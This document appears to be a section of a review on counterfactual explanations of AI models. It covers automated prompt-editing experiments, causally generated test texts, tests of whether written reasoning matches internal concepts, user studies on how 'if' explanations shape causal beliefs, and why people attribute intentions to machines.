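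In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments with a system called CHIVE. It looks for surprising replies to real users' prompts, edits the prompts and measures the effect. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, the error occurred in only one of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused it. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

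Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to train models to answer questions such as "If the parameters had other names, would your description change?" The models became much better at this, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation.

The training doesn't seem to have given the models special insight into themselves. A model that had learned from experiments on a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model predicted its own. The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanation, but it used different models and a different test, so the question remains open. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained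 specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

Another difficulty is that training can change the behaviour that the model is learning to explain. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that the explanations given by Qwen3-8B, a small model, kept up with its changing behaviour if at least about 70% of the training labels described its current behaviour correctly. At 60% or less, the explanations became unreliable.

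### Texts built from a causal model

It is easy to change an income from £30,000 to £45,000, but much less clear how to change an applicant's gender in a written CV. One could replace the name and pronouns, but if gender influences education and work experience, those parts of the CV might have been different too.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this uncertainty by writing the causal model themselves. LIBERTy is a set of test data on three topics: CV screening, diagnosis from patients' descriptions, and the risk of violence against nurses. It creates each pair of texts as follows:

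1. A structural causal model generates values for concepts such as gender, education and experience, using equations and random influences.
2. GPT-4o writes a text that expresses these values, based on an outline and some personal details about the author. Random variation is switched off.
3. To create the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps the random influences as they were, and recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one.
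4. GPT-4o writes the new text from the same outline and personal details.

The real effect of the change on a model is the difference between its outputs for the two texts, f(x′) − f(x), where f gives a probability for each class. LIBERTy uses these effects to judge methods that estimate how much a concept matters. One of its measures, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which a method identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Suppose that changing an applicant's education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30 and changing their age raises it by 0.05. A method that gives education 8 points and age 2 points has the order right, even though its scores are on a different scale.

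The best method had an average order-faithfulness of 0.74. It searches existing texts for one that resembles the original but has the new value of the concept, then compares the model's outputs for the two. Asking a language model to edit the original text scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. Such edits had done well on an earlier set of restaurant reviews, but its reference texts were edits by people. Toker and colleagues conclude that language models scored well on the earlier test mainly because they edit like humans.

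These edits may be useful for some purposes despite the low score. LIBERTy counts the indirect effects of a change, such as the effect of gender on education. The editing model had information about which concepts could change as a result, but it didn't have the equations that determined how. An edit that changed only the stated gender might still show correctly whether the screening model reacts to gender itself.

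The equations in LIBERTy define which texts to compare, and running the model on those texts shows how it responds, so the equations don't have to be true of real hospitals or employers. The comparisons also measure how strongly models react to different concepts. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o reacts little to demographic concepts, probably because of its later training. Their results for CVs fit this, but in the data about nurses, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models.

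### A causal graph of the model's inference

LIBERTy starts from a known causal model of how the texts arise. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to discover an unknown one: how a language model gets from a text, through concepts such as "sensitivity to light", to its answer. Their method has four stages:

1. The model classifies a set of texts, and its own answers replace the correct ones.
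2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and records for each text which classes each concept supports.
3. The model edits the texts one concept at a time, and each accepted edit becomes the starting point for the next. This produces chains of texts with combinations of concepts that were rare or absent in the original data.
4. A causal discovery program uses all these texts to work out which concepts directly influence each other and the answer.

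In the third stage, the program accepts an edit only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. If an edit fails, the model can try again up to five times.

The researchers tested the method with three language models. They had no correct graph to compare with, so they checked how well the concepts that a graph identified as direct causes of an answer predicted that answer. These concepts predicted it with 63% to 84% accuracy, depending on the model and the task, which was two to eight percentage points higher than the average for other sets of concepts.

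This is fairly weak evidence for the arrows in the graph, since a concept can predict an answer without causing it. The method also assumes that the text affects the answer only through the chosen concepts, and it uses the same model to label the concepts, write the edits and judge them. A stronger test would be to change a concept that, according to the graph, doesn't influence the answer, and check whether the answer stays the same.

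### Does the written reasoning matter?

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can intervene on the model's internal activity to test whether the answer depends on the same things as the reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate components, which they treat as concepts. They ran each model once with written reasoning and once without it, and found the concepts that were active just before the answer in both runs. They then removed these concepts from the run without reasoning and measured the drop in the answer's probability:

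Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

Removing the shared concepts often greatly lowered the probability, while removing random concepts that were active in only one run had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of the drop. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the concepts whose removal lowered the probability never appeared in the written reasoning.

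Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability slightly less than removing the same number of the most active concepts, whether or not those were shared. The shared concepts may therefore matter because they are strongly active rather than because they are shared, so the test can't show that the model needed the reasoning it wrote.

### When an edit changes too much

An experiment that edits a text measures the effect of the whole edit, which may change more than the researcher intended. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light." To remove the sensitivity to light, a model might rewrite this as "I feel a strong headache since this morning." But the rewrite also adds when the headache began, which could affect the diagnosis.

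Deb Purkayastha and colleagues tested whether race and sex affected models' medical answers. They added phrases such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" to the beginning of each question, and 20.3% of the answers changed. But one of the questions was already about a 25-year-old woman, so the edited version described a patient with two ages and two sexes. The contradiction could have caused the change in the model's answer. The researchers also left some random variation in the models' replies, so some answers might have changed without any edit.

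Karvonen and colleagues filter out experiments that change several things at once and those where almost any rewording alters the result. Further edits can help separate the possible causes. In the randomNum example, the error disappeared when the parameters had new names, and any new names could have had that effect. But the error came back when they were called "upper" and "lower" and stayed rare when they were called "multiplier" and "offset", so it depended on whether the names suggested a range.

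## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand, and what do they lead people to believe?

People tend to like counterfactual explanations, but there is little evidence that reading them helps people predict a model's output better than reading ordinary "because" explanations does. Counterfactual explanations can also lead people to believe that changing a feature would change the outcome in the world, when the explanation concerned only the model's output.

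Researchers have to measure separately whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the model, and whether their beliefs about the world are true. Suppose a loan applicant reads "if your income had been £45,000, the bank would have approved the loan". Researchers can ask the applicant how helpful the explanation is. To find out whether the applicant understands the model, they have to describe other applicants and ask what the bank would decide. To test beliefs about the world, they can ask whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. The explanation gives no reason to believe that it would.

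### "If" compared with "because"

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, asked people to try an app that judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit from their weight, gender, units of alcohol, duration of drinking, and whether they had eaten. Participants saw sixteen cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation. About half read counterfactual explanations, such as "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more". The others read causal explanations with the same content, such as "she was under the limit because she drank little". All participants rated how helpful each explanation was, then judged sixteen new cases without seeing the app's decisions.

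Other participants did the same with an invented app about chemical safety. It used the same numbers under technical names, so these participants had no everyday knowledge to rely on. Celar and Byrne report 731 participants across their four experiments, but the groups they describe add up to 720.

| Experiment | Task in the new cases | App's decisions | Explanation rated more helpful | Explanation that led to more agreement with the app | Average agreement (alcohol, chemicals) |
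|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict the app's decision | Correct | Counterfactual | No difference | 66%, 56% |
| 2 | Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | Correct | Counterfactual, but not significantly | Counterfactual | 63%, 57% |
| 3a | Predict the app's decision | Wrong | No difference | No difference | 42%, 52% |
| 3b | Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | Wrong | No difference | No difference | 43%, 53% |

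In the first experiment, people found the counterfactual explanations more helpful but were no better at predicting the app's output. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the task was hard because all the cases were close to the limit. Everyone read one kind of explanation or the other, so we can't tell from this experiment how much either kind helped. Some of the 66% accuracy must have come from what people already knew about alcohol.

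In the second experiment, people imagined that the details were their own and decided what they would do. Those who had read counterfactual explanations agreed with the app more often, and the paper calls this greater accuracy. Citing only one of these two experiments is therefore misleading about whether counterfactuals improve accuracy.

The second result also looks less encouraging when safe and unsafe cases are separated. Readers of counterfactual explanations agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often than readers of causal ones when the new case was safe, judging by the middle of the reported confidence interval, but about 8 points less often when it was unsafe. Choosing to drive means agreeing with the app in a safe case and disagreeing with it in an unsafe one. Readers of counterfactual explanations were therefore more willing to drive, or to handle the chemical, whether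 or not it was safe. Their overall score rose only because they gained more in the safe cases than they lost in the unsafe ones.

Celar and Byrne suggest another interpretation, that an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual explanation of a safe case does this ("she would have been over the limit if…"), and so does a causal explanation of an unsafe one. If this is right, a refused applicant might learn more from "because your income was low" than from a counterfactual. But all the participants had read explanations of both safe and unsafe cases, and the new cases came with no explanation. A greater willingness to take the risk accounts for the result at least as well.

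In the last two experiments, the app got every case wrong and its explanations were wrong too, implying, for example, that drinking less would put a person over the limit. People rated these explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about alcohol, but not chemicals, to notice the mistakes. Even after seeing sixteen wrong decisions about alcohol, they mostly relied on what they knew about drinking and expected the app to get the new cases right, so they predicted its decisions correctly only 42% of the time.

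*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) gives further evidence that counterfactual explanations persuade people. In five experiments on risky choices, an AI system proposed an option that people don't usually choose, and they switched to it when the system gave a counterfactual explanation. Without one, they seldom followed the system, and were less inclined to switch than when a human expert proposed the same option. The switches show that the explanations influenced people's choices, but not that people understood the system any better.

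Dai also compared counterfactual explanations with statements about the future, such as "if your income rises to £45,000, the bank will approve the loan". People understood the app equally well with both and were equally satisfied. The past tense therefore seems to have no special advantage, at least for the app in those experiments.

### What people like about an explanation

Celar and Byrne adapted their alcohol app from *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), which had also asked participants about satisfaction and trust at the end of the experiment. Satisfaction and trust were both highest for counterfactual explanations, slightly lower for plain descriptions, and lowest for causal explanations. According to Celar and Byrne, counterfactual and causal explanations had helped people equally to predict the app's output in that experiment too.

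Preferences can reverse in a different setting. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people six confusing scenes in an automated home or office, such as a speaker that was on for no obvious reason. The participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often than the counterfactual, but also ranked it last more often. On a five-point scale, they rated the clarity of the wording at 4.24 for causal explanations and 2.94 for counterfactuals. For useful content, counterfactuals scored 3.65 and causal explanations 3.53.

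The study had only 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts, which is too few to establish a difference of 0.12. The explanations in each pair also differed in more than wording. In one scene, the causal explanation said the light was dim because only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual one said the light would have been brighter if a device had been connected to the projector. Participants did not have to predict what the system would do. They seemed to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they could act on them, which is plausible but needs a larger test.

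For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight scales, including overall satisfaction, feasibility, completeness and fairness. The explanations came from algorithms applied to standard datasets, but the researchers altered some of them to get a wider range of good and bad examples. People generally understood the wording, with an average rating of 4.82 on a six-point scale, but were less satisfied with the explanations overall, with an average of 3.02.

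In a later analysis, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each person's satisfaction from the other seven ratings. Feasibility and "trust" predicted it best. Trust meant agreeing with the statement "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome". This is a belief about cause and effect, and it could be about the model's output or about the world. For example, someone who doubts that a change in diet would prevent diabetes might give a low rating to an explanation that correctly describes what the model would predict.

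Satisfaction may therefore depend partly on whether an explanation fits what people already believe about causes. These ratings can't show how much, because people who like an explanation may rate it highly on every scale. Even without feasibility and trust, the other ratings accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction. People with medical training or machine-learning experience also had different rating patterns from other participants.

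This matters for developers who want to use such ratings to improve their methods. The 2024 paper also describes language models trained to predict whether a rating would fall into one of three levels, with up to 85% accuracy. A developer who chose explanations by their predicted ratings could favour those that sound like good causal advice. None of the rating scales measures validity, so the developer would have to test that separately.

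People can also rate explanations higher when they are less minimal. The 2025 paper cites research in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, and doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. A counterfactual that changes only income may therefore seem incomplete, although most programs aim for that kind of explanation.

### Better results without better knowledge

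People can also get better at using a model without being able to describe how it works. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested this with a game in which players fed a pack of aliens. In each of twelve rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, the player learned which choices would have given a better result.

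The pack grew with the amount of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Players didn't know this rule. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, which changed the player's choice as little as possible. The other group saw plausible ones, which had to be combinations from the model's training data.

Players who saw the closest counterfactuals did better than those who saw the plausible ones, with clear differences in the last two rounds. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the plausible counterfactuals were typical of the data. Players may find it easier to learn from a small change to their own choice than from a combination that differs in several ways. Typical examples also mean little to players who don't yet know what is typical in an alien zoo, so plausibility might help more in a familiar subject such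 as loans.

The players who had seen the closest counterfactuals did better, but they showed no greater knowledge of the rule when asked which plants mattered. They classified an average of 2.9 of the five plants correctly, compared with 3.2 in the other group and 2.5 for guessing, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups also found the explanations about equally useful, so neither the ratings nor the players' own accounts would have shown which kind worked better.

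Players could also succeed by copying the suggested combinations, which requires little understanding. The researchers excluded 26 of the 100 players from the final analysis for seeming inattentive or repeatedly making the same choices. In a separate experiment with the same game, they had found that closest counterfactuals helped more than no explanation. Lim and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit when people studied a series of explanations before a test, so the game's repeated practice may have mattered.

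The game can't show whether counterfactual explanations give people false beliefs about causes. The model's output determined how the pack grew, so players who treated the model's features as causes of growth were right. The same assumption could be wrong for a bank's model, which predicts whether someone will repay a loan but doesn't determine it.

### Degrees, penthouses and office plants

To test beliefs about causes directly, Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They chose nine features:

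- education and working in the public or private sector, which most people would expect to affect salary;
- expensive clothes, expensive haircuts, skiing holidays and a rented penthouse, which are more likely to result from a high salary;
- an office plant, a smart watch and hours of sleep, which have little obvious connection with it.

The 93 participants were in three groups. The first considered the features without hearing of any AI system. The second learned that an AI system used the features to predict salaries and that it predicted less than £30,000 for Tom. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned a plant.

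For each feature, participants answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The first was whether they would expect employees with that feature to have a higher salary, which measured how well they thought it predicted salary. The second was whether they would recommend that Tom get the feature in the hope of earning more. Someone who understands that a feature can predict salary without raising it can expect penthouse tenants to earn a lot and still advise Tom not to rent a penthouse.

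People thought the features were better predictors of salary if they had heard about the AI system's prediction. Adding counterfactual explanations didn't significantly strengthen this belief. But people who read the explanations were more willing than either of the other groups to recommend that Tom act on the features, for example by buying an office plant.

The increase appeared for most features, but not for education and sector, which people already tended to recommend. The explanation could change fewer people's minds about those two, and a belief that they affect salary is more likely to be true.

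Tešić and Hahn describe the effect as relatively small (effect size η² = 0.03). The group a person was in accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers. Much of the rest probably came from the features themselves, since recommending a degree is very different from recommending an office plant.

The figure also suggests a weakness in the analysis. The test statistic for the recommendations was 27, and the usual formula gives 0.03 only if the number of observations is the number of answers, 93 × 9 = 837:

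(27 − 3 + 1) / (837 − 3) = 0.03

The paper's significance tests treat nine answers from one person as if they came from nine people. Someone who gives Tom one generous recommendation will probably give others, so the tests overstate the evidence. But the effect appeared again in a second experiment with new participants, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The design also can't show that the word "if" was responsible, because no group read a different explanation of the same features, such as "the system predicted a low salary partly because Tom has no office plant". The story also told participants that they had found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, so some may have taken the explanations as advice and passed it on without forming any belief about plants. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to include a group that reads causal explanations and ask participants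 whether owning a plant affects salary.

### Why "if" suggests a cause

Research on counterfactual thinking still gives good reasons to expect the effect. People constantly use counterfactuals to talk about causes. In an example that Tešić and Hahn take from earlier research, a runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller, becomes tired and loses the race. People blame the painkiller more if another one would have worked without tiring her than if the alternative would have made her just as tired. They judge what the painkiller did by imagining what would have happened without it.

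Counterfactuals also influence what people believe about causes. Celar and Byrne report that after people read or think of a sentence such as "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time", they become more convinced that the lack of time caused the low marks.

One theory explains counterfactual reasoning by how people picture what they read. According to this theory, "I got high marks because I had extra time" initially brings to mind one possibility, in which the writer had extra time and got high marks. "If I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" brings to mind both the imagined possibility and the real one, in which the writer had neither the extra time nor the high marks. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard counterfactuals looked at pictures of both possibilities, while people who heard causal statements looked only at a picture of the facts.

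The two possibilities in a counterfactual explanation differ in both the supposed cause and its effect, so they look like the results of a small experiment, and for the bank's classifier they are. In Tom's case, the model predicts a salary of less than £30,000 without a plant and at least £30,000 with one. A reader who forgets that these are predictions is left thinking that the plant raises Tom's salary. This would explain Tešić and Hahn's result, but they didn't test whether people remembered the explanations this way.

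People also use counterfactual thoughts to plan. They have these thoughts most often after something has gone wrong, and they tend to imagine changing events they could have controlled. "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" leads easily to "I will study more". A refusal from a bank is the kind of event that prompts such thoughts, and a counterfactual explanation gives the applicant one.

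But people can accept a counterfactual without thinking that it names the cause of what happened. When a drunk driver hits someone, they tend to say that the driver caused the crash, but that it wouldn't have happened if the victim had taken another route home. Tom's adviser may likewise not think that his salary is low because he has no plant, but may still think that buying one could help. Tešić and Hahn's question about recommendations measures the belief that a change could help, which is the kind of belief that matters most to someone deciding what to do.

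### What a warning can correct

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment tested whether a warning would help. They recruited 271 people for six groups. Three groups repeated the first experiment, and the other three also read a note that correlation isn't causation. In these groups, people who saw the counterfactual explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes a higher salary.

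People who read the counterfactual explanations without the note were again the most willing to recommend acting on the features. Adding the note made them less willing, and their willingness no longer differed significantly from that of people who had seen only the prediction. The note didn't significantly change how well they thought the features predicted salary, so it didn't simply make them dismiss the AI system.

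But people who read both the explanations and the warning were still more willing to recommend acting on the features than people in either group that never heard of the AI system. In this larger experiment, the prediction alone had raised people's willingness, and the warning didn't significantly reduce that increase. The warning seems to have removed the added effect of the counterfactual explanations, but not the effect of knowing that an AI system used the features.

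The evidence for the warning's effect is also weaker than the evidence for the original effect. Comparing people who read the explanations with and without the note gave a p-value of 0.01, and this analysis probably treats each person's nine answers as independent too. The note had its own page, and a reminder came before the questions, so a single line at the bottom of a bank's letter might have much less effect. The experiment took about nine minutes, and nobody checked whether the warning's effect lasted beyond it.

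A general warning doesn't help Tom distinguish features that affect salary, such as a degree, from those that don't, such as an office plant. Someone who took the warning seriously might ignore even features that do affect salary.

### Explanations and the wish to appeal

An explanation may also change whether people accept a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes research in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. None of the explanations were counterfactual.

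On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

A general explanation of how an AI system works reduced people's wish to appeal almost as much as an explanation of their own case, even though it gives them little reason to think the system was right about them. Reducing the wish to appeal is welcome if the decision is correct, but it could discourage people from challenging a mistake. Real litigants with something at stake may also react differently from people who imagine a case. A test of counterfactual explanations would have to include some wrong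 decisions and measure whether people became better at recognising which ones to appeal.

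## Why do people attribute beliefs and intentions to models?

People attribute beliefs and intentions to machines mainly because doing so makes the machines' behaviour easier to predict and explain, and because people already explain each other's behaviour this way. Someone who says "the bank's computer thought I couldn't afford the loan" may not believe that computers think. But such words affect what people expect of a system, and researchers disagree about when an explanation should use them.

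### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen after its battery light comes on. Someone could describe this event from any of the three stances:

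| Stance | What the observer relies on | Description of the vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The laws of physics and what the thing consists of | The battery's voltage has dropped. This changes the currents in the circuits, so one wheel turns faster than the other. |
| Design | What the makers built the thing to do | The software steers the cleaner to its docking station when the charge is low. |
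| Intentional | Beliefs, desires and the assumption that the thing acts rationally | It wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in the kitchen. |

The physical stance works for everything but usually takes far too much effort. The design stance is quicker, though it can fail if the machine is broken. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires.

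Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An observer who knows nothing about the program can predict the computer's move by listing the 20 or 30 legal moves, ranking them by how well they help it win, and expecting one of the best few (Zerilli 2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*). Calculating the flow of electrons or following millions of lines of code might predict the move more exactly, but hardly anyone could do it.

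The intentional stance is of little use for predicting what an alarm clock will do, or the loan classifier from the first section. Anyone who can add up income, debt and years in the job can predict all of the classifier's outputs, and gains nothing by supposing it distrusts people with debts. A neural network with millions of weights also has an exact formula, but reading the formula doesn't help anyone predict the output.

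### Four proposed causes

Dennett emphasised that people attribute beliefs and intentions because doing so makes behaviour easier to predict. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) add that goals stay useful for prediction when circumstances change. For example, if we know that a woman intends to drive home, we can predict that she will get there even if her usual road is closed, which we couldn't predict from her usual route alone.

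Another proposed cause is that the mechanism is hidden, so people have no other way to explain what the model does. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who know how such systems work also attribute beliefs and intentions to them. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which computer science students who had studied AI attributed human-like mental abilities to AI systems, as did people without that training.

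Language also seems to encourage people to attribute beliefs and intentions to models. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in the user's input, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a ready-made sentence. A user who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" might get the reply "Your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. This is only an anecdote, and wanting privacy doesn't prove that she thought the program understood her. The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues cite is better evidence, because the effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language.

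People attribute intentions even to things that don't use language and have no complicated hidden mechanism. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. All but one of the 34 viewers in the first group described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased or fought each other.

This result fits the fourth proposed cause, that people are used to explaining behaviour by reasons. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people explain unintentional behaviour by causes ("she slipped because the floor was wet") and intentional behaviour mostly by what the person believed and wanted ("she ran because she wanted to catch the train"). Infants begin to interpret movement in terms of goals at about age one. Adults in a hurry sometimes even accept purposes as explanations of natural processes.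 Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, argues that people apply this habit to machines because they have practised it since childhood and have no separate strategy for advanced technology.

### An experiment with a blue car

Gyevnar and colleagues studied how people explain a car's behaviour and which explanations other people prefer. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a corner because a building blocks the view, turns right, and stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

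Each of 54 participants watched seven animations and learned where the blue car was going. For half of them, the researchers called it a "self-driving car", and for the others just a "car". The participants then did four things for each scene:

- describe what the car did;
- explain why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal (a teleological explanation, which cites a purpose);
- explain how the scene influenced it (a mechanistic explanation);
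- describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently (a counterfactual explanation).

This produced 1,347 usable answers. The researchers then recruited 382 other people to rate the 986 answers that weren't plain descriptions. Each rater saw 13 explanations of one scene and judged on five-point scales whether each was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These three ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. The raters also judged whether each explanation helped them decide when to trust the car, and how much it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions.

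Counterfactual explanations got the lowest quality scores. The differences were small, with coefficients of 0.10 for mechanistic and 0.09 for teleological explanations in the statistical model, but they were clearly greater than zero. They remained after the researchers accounted for the length and complexity of the answers. The differences in trust were even smaller, and the one between teleological and counterfactual explanations could have been due to chance.

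The instruction to write about purpose therefore worked no better than the instruction to write about influences. But raters preferred explanations that seemed to mention the car's purpose, whatever the writers had been asked for. Perceived purpose predicted quality and trust better than any other feature, including the number of causes and attention to other road users.

Many writers mentioned purposes without being asked. About 38% of the plain descriptions contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". That figure probably overstates how often people thought the car had intentions, since the researchers also counted "need to" and "have to". Of the rated explanations, 73% combined at least two types. A writer might say, for example, that the car saw the crossing and stopped to let people cross.

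Calling the car self-driving made no difference to the quality scores or to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people are as willing to attribute goals to an autonomous vehicle as to a human driver. However, they varied the label only for the writers. The raters all answered questions about a "self-driving car", so the experiment didn't test whether readers want something different from an explanation when a human is driving.

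Two other features of the design may have put counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage. People writing these explanations had to invent a change to the scene, while the raters judged how well the explanation accounted for what the car had actually done. The raters also didn't know where the car was going, so an explanation that mentioned its destination gave them new information. As the previous section showed, a high rating doesn't mean an explanation helps anyone predict what a system will do.

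### What a purpose adds

Gyevnar and colleagues also suggest a deeper reason for the low ratings. The usual counterfactual explanation of the scene at the crossing would be "if no one had been crossing, the car would not have stopped", which gives the cause of the stop but not its purpose. The sentence "if it had not stopped, it would have hit them" gives the purpose by changing the car's action instead of the cause and describing the result that the car avoided.

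The usual counterfactual for the loan applicant is "if your income had been £45,000, the bank would have approved the loan". One that conveys the bank's purpose would be "if the bank had approved your loan, it would probably have lost money". Gyevnar and colleagues think people may reasonably expect an explanation of a refusal to cover the bank's financial goals, not just how its model works.

Running the classifier again can't confirm the sentence about losing money, though, because that depends on how likely the applicant is to repay.

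A purpose is also harder to establish than a consequence. Suppose the car's software makes it stop at every crossing, whether or not anyone is there. The car would still have hit the pedestrians if it hadn't stopped, but it didn't stop to avoid them. To find out whether avoiding people is its purpose, we would have to change the scene in several ways, for example by removing the pedestrians or putting them where only steering could prevent a collision. If the car drives on in the first case and steers away in the second, the purpose is a good summary of its behaviour. The evidence for it would be many counterfactuals about what the car does.

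### Machines, tools and companions

How people talk about a system can change which mental abilities others attribute to it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched one of three videos about large language models, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's stances, and the rest watched none. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video explained which tasks they suit, and the companion video presented them as potential social partners with intentions. All three had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator.

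The participants then rated on seven-point scales how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, which the researchers sorted into three groups by how the answers went together:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other videos or none |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also includes having intentions and holding beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
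| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Only the companion video raised the ratings. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. The machine video explained the mechanism but didn't lower the ratings. This is some evidence against the idea that people attribute minds to models because they can't see how the models work, but a short video can't make a language model's workings transparent.

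People trusted language models' outputs most after watching the tool video, at 4.77, and least after the companion video, at 4.31.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video had about the same effect as nine months earlier. Overall, people rated language models' cognitive capacities slightly lower than before, at 5.22 instead of 5.58. The second experiment shows that the effect lasts as the technology becomes more familiar. Because the same team used the same videos both times, it does not show that other ways of presenting a model as a companion would have the same effect.

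This time, the participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from prewritten answers by an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with about 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. The videos made no overall difference, but those who saw the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers. A description of how a model works may therefore make people more alert to its mistakes, even if it doesn't change what they think about its mind.

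### Do people mean it literally?

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that most people don't literally believe that language models have intentions. Five items on the shorter list (having intentions, holding beliefs, having thoughts, having free will and being self-aware) received an average rating of 2.14 in the first experiment and 2.19 in the second, close to the bottom of the scale. Yet people in the driving experiment readily wrote about what a car was trying to do. The two teams studied different systems and different people, but the contrast makes sense if "the car stopped to let them cross" is often a convenient way of speaking.

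Datteri describes Dennett's theory as saying that an observer can treat a vacuum cleaner as if it had beliefs and desires without believing that it really has them. The observer does this only to predict and explain what it does.

Datteri adds that attributing a desire isn't enough to predict behaviour. A pedestrian who thinks an approaching driverless car wants to avoid hurting anyone will expect it to stop only if she also assumes that it acts rationally on that desire. Studies of whether people take the intentional stance towards robots usually test only whether people attribute mental states to them, and leave out the assumption of rationality.

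People can also see a system as rational without attributing desires to it. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range, but we don't have to suppose that it wants to. Similarly, a company can state a system's goal without implying that the system has a mind. A bank could write "we use this system to identify loans that customers are likely to repay", which attributes the purpose to the bank.

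Philosophers disagree about whether having a belief is anything more than behaving in ways we can predict by taking the intentional stance. Dennett saw little point in separating literal from metaphorical uses of "belief". Zerilli similarly holds that we can use the word without settling what beliefs are, as long as something plays the same role in predicting a machine's behaviour as a belief plays in predicting a person's. Papagni sides with John Searle, who objected that treating a machine as if it had mental states is different from its having them.

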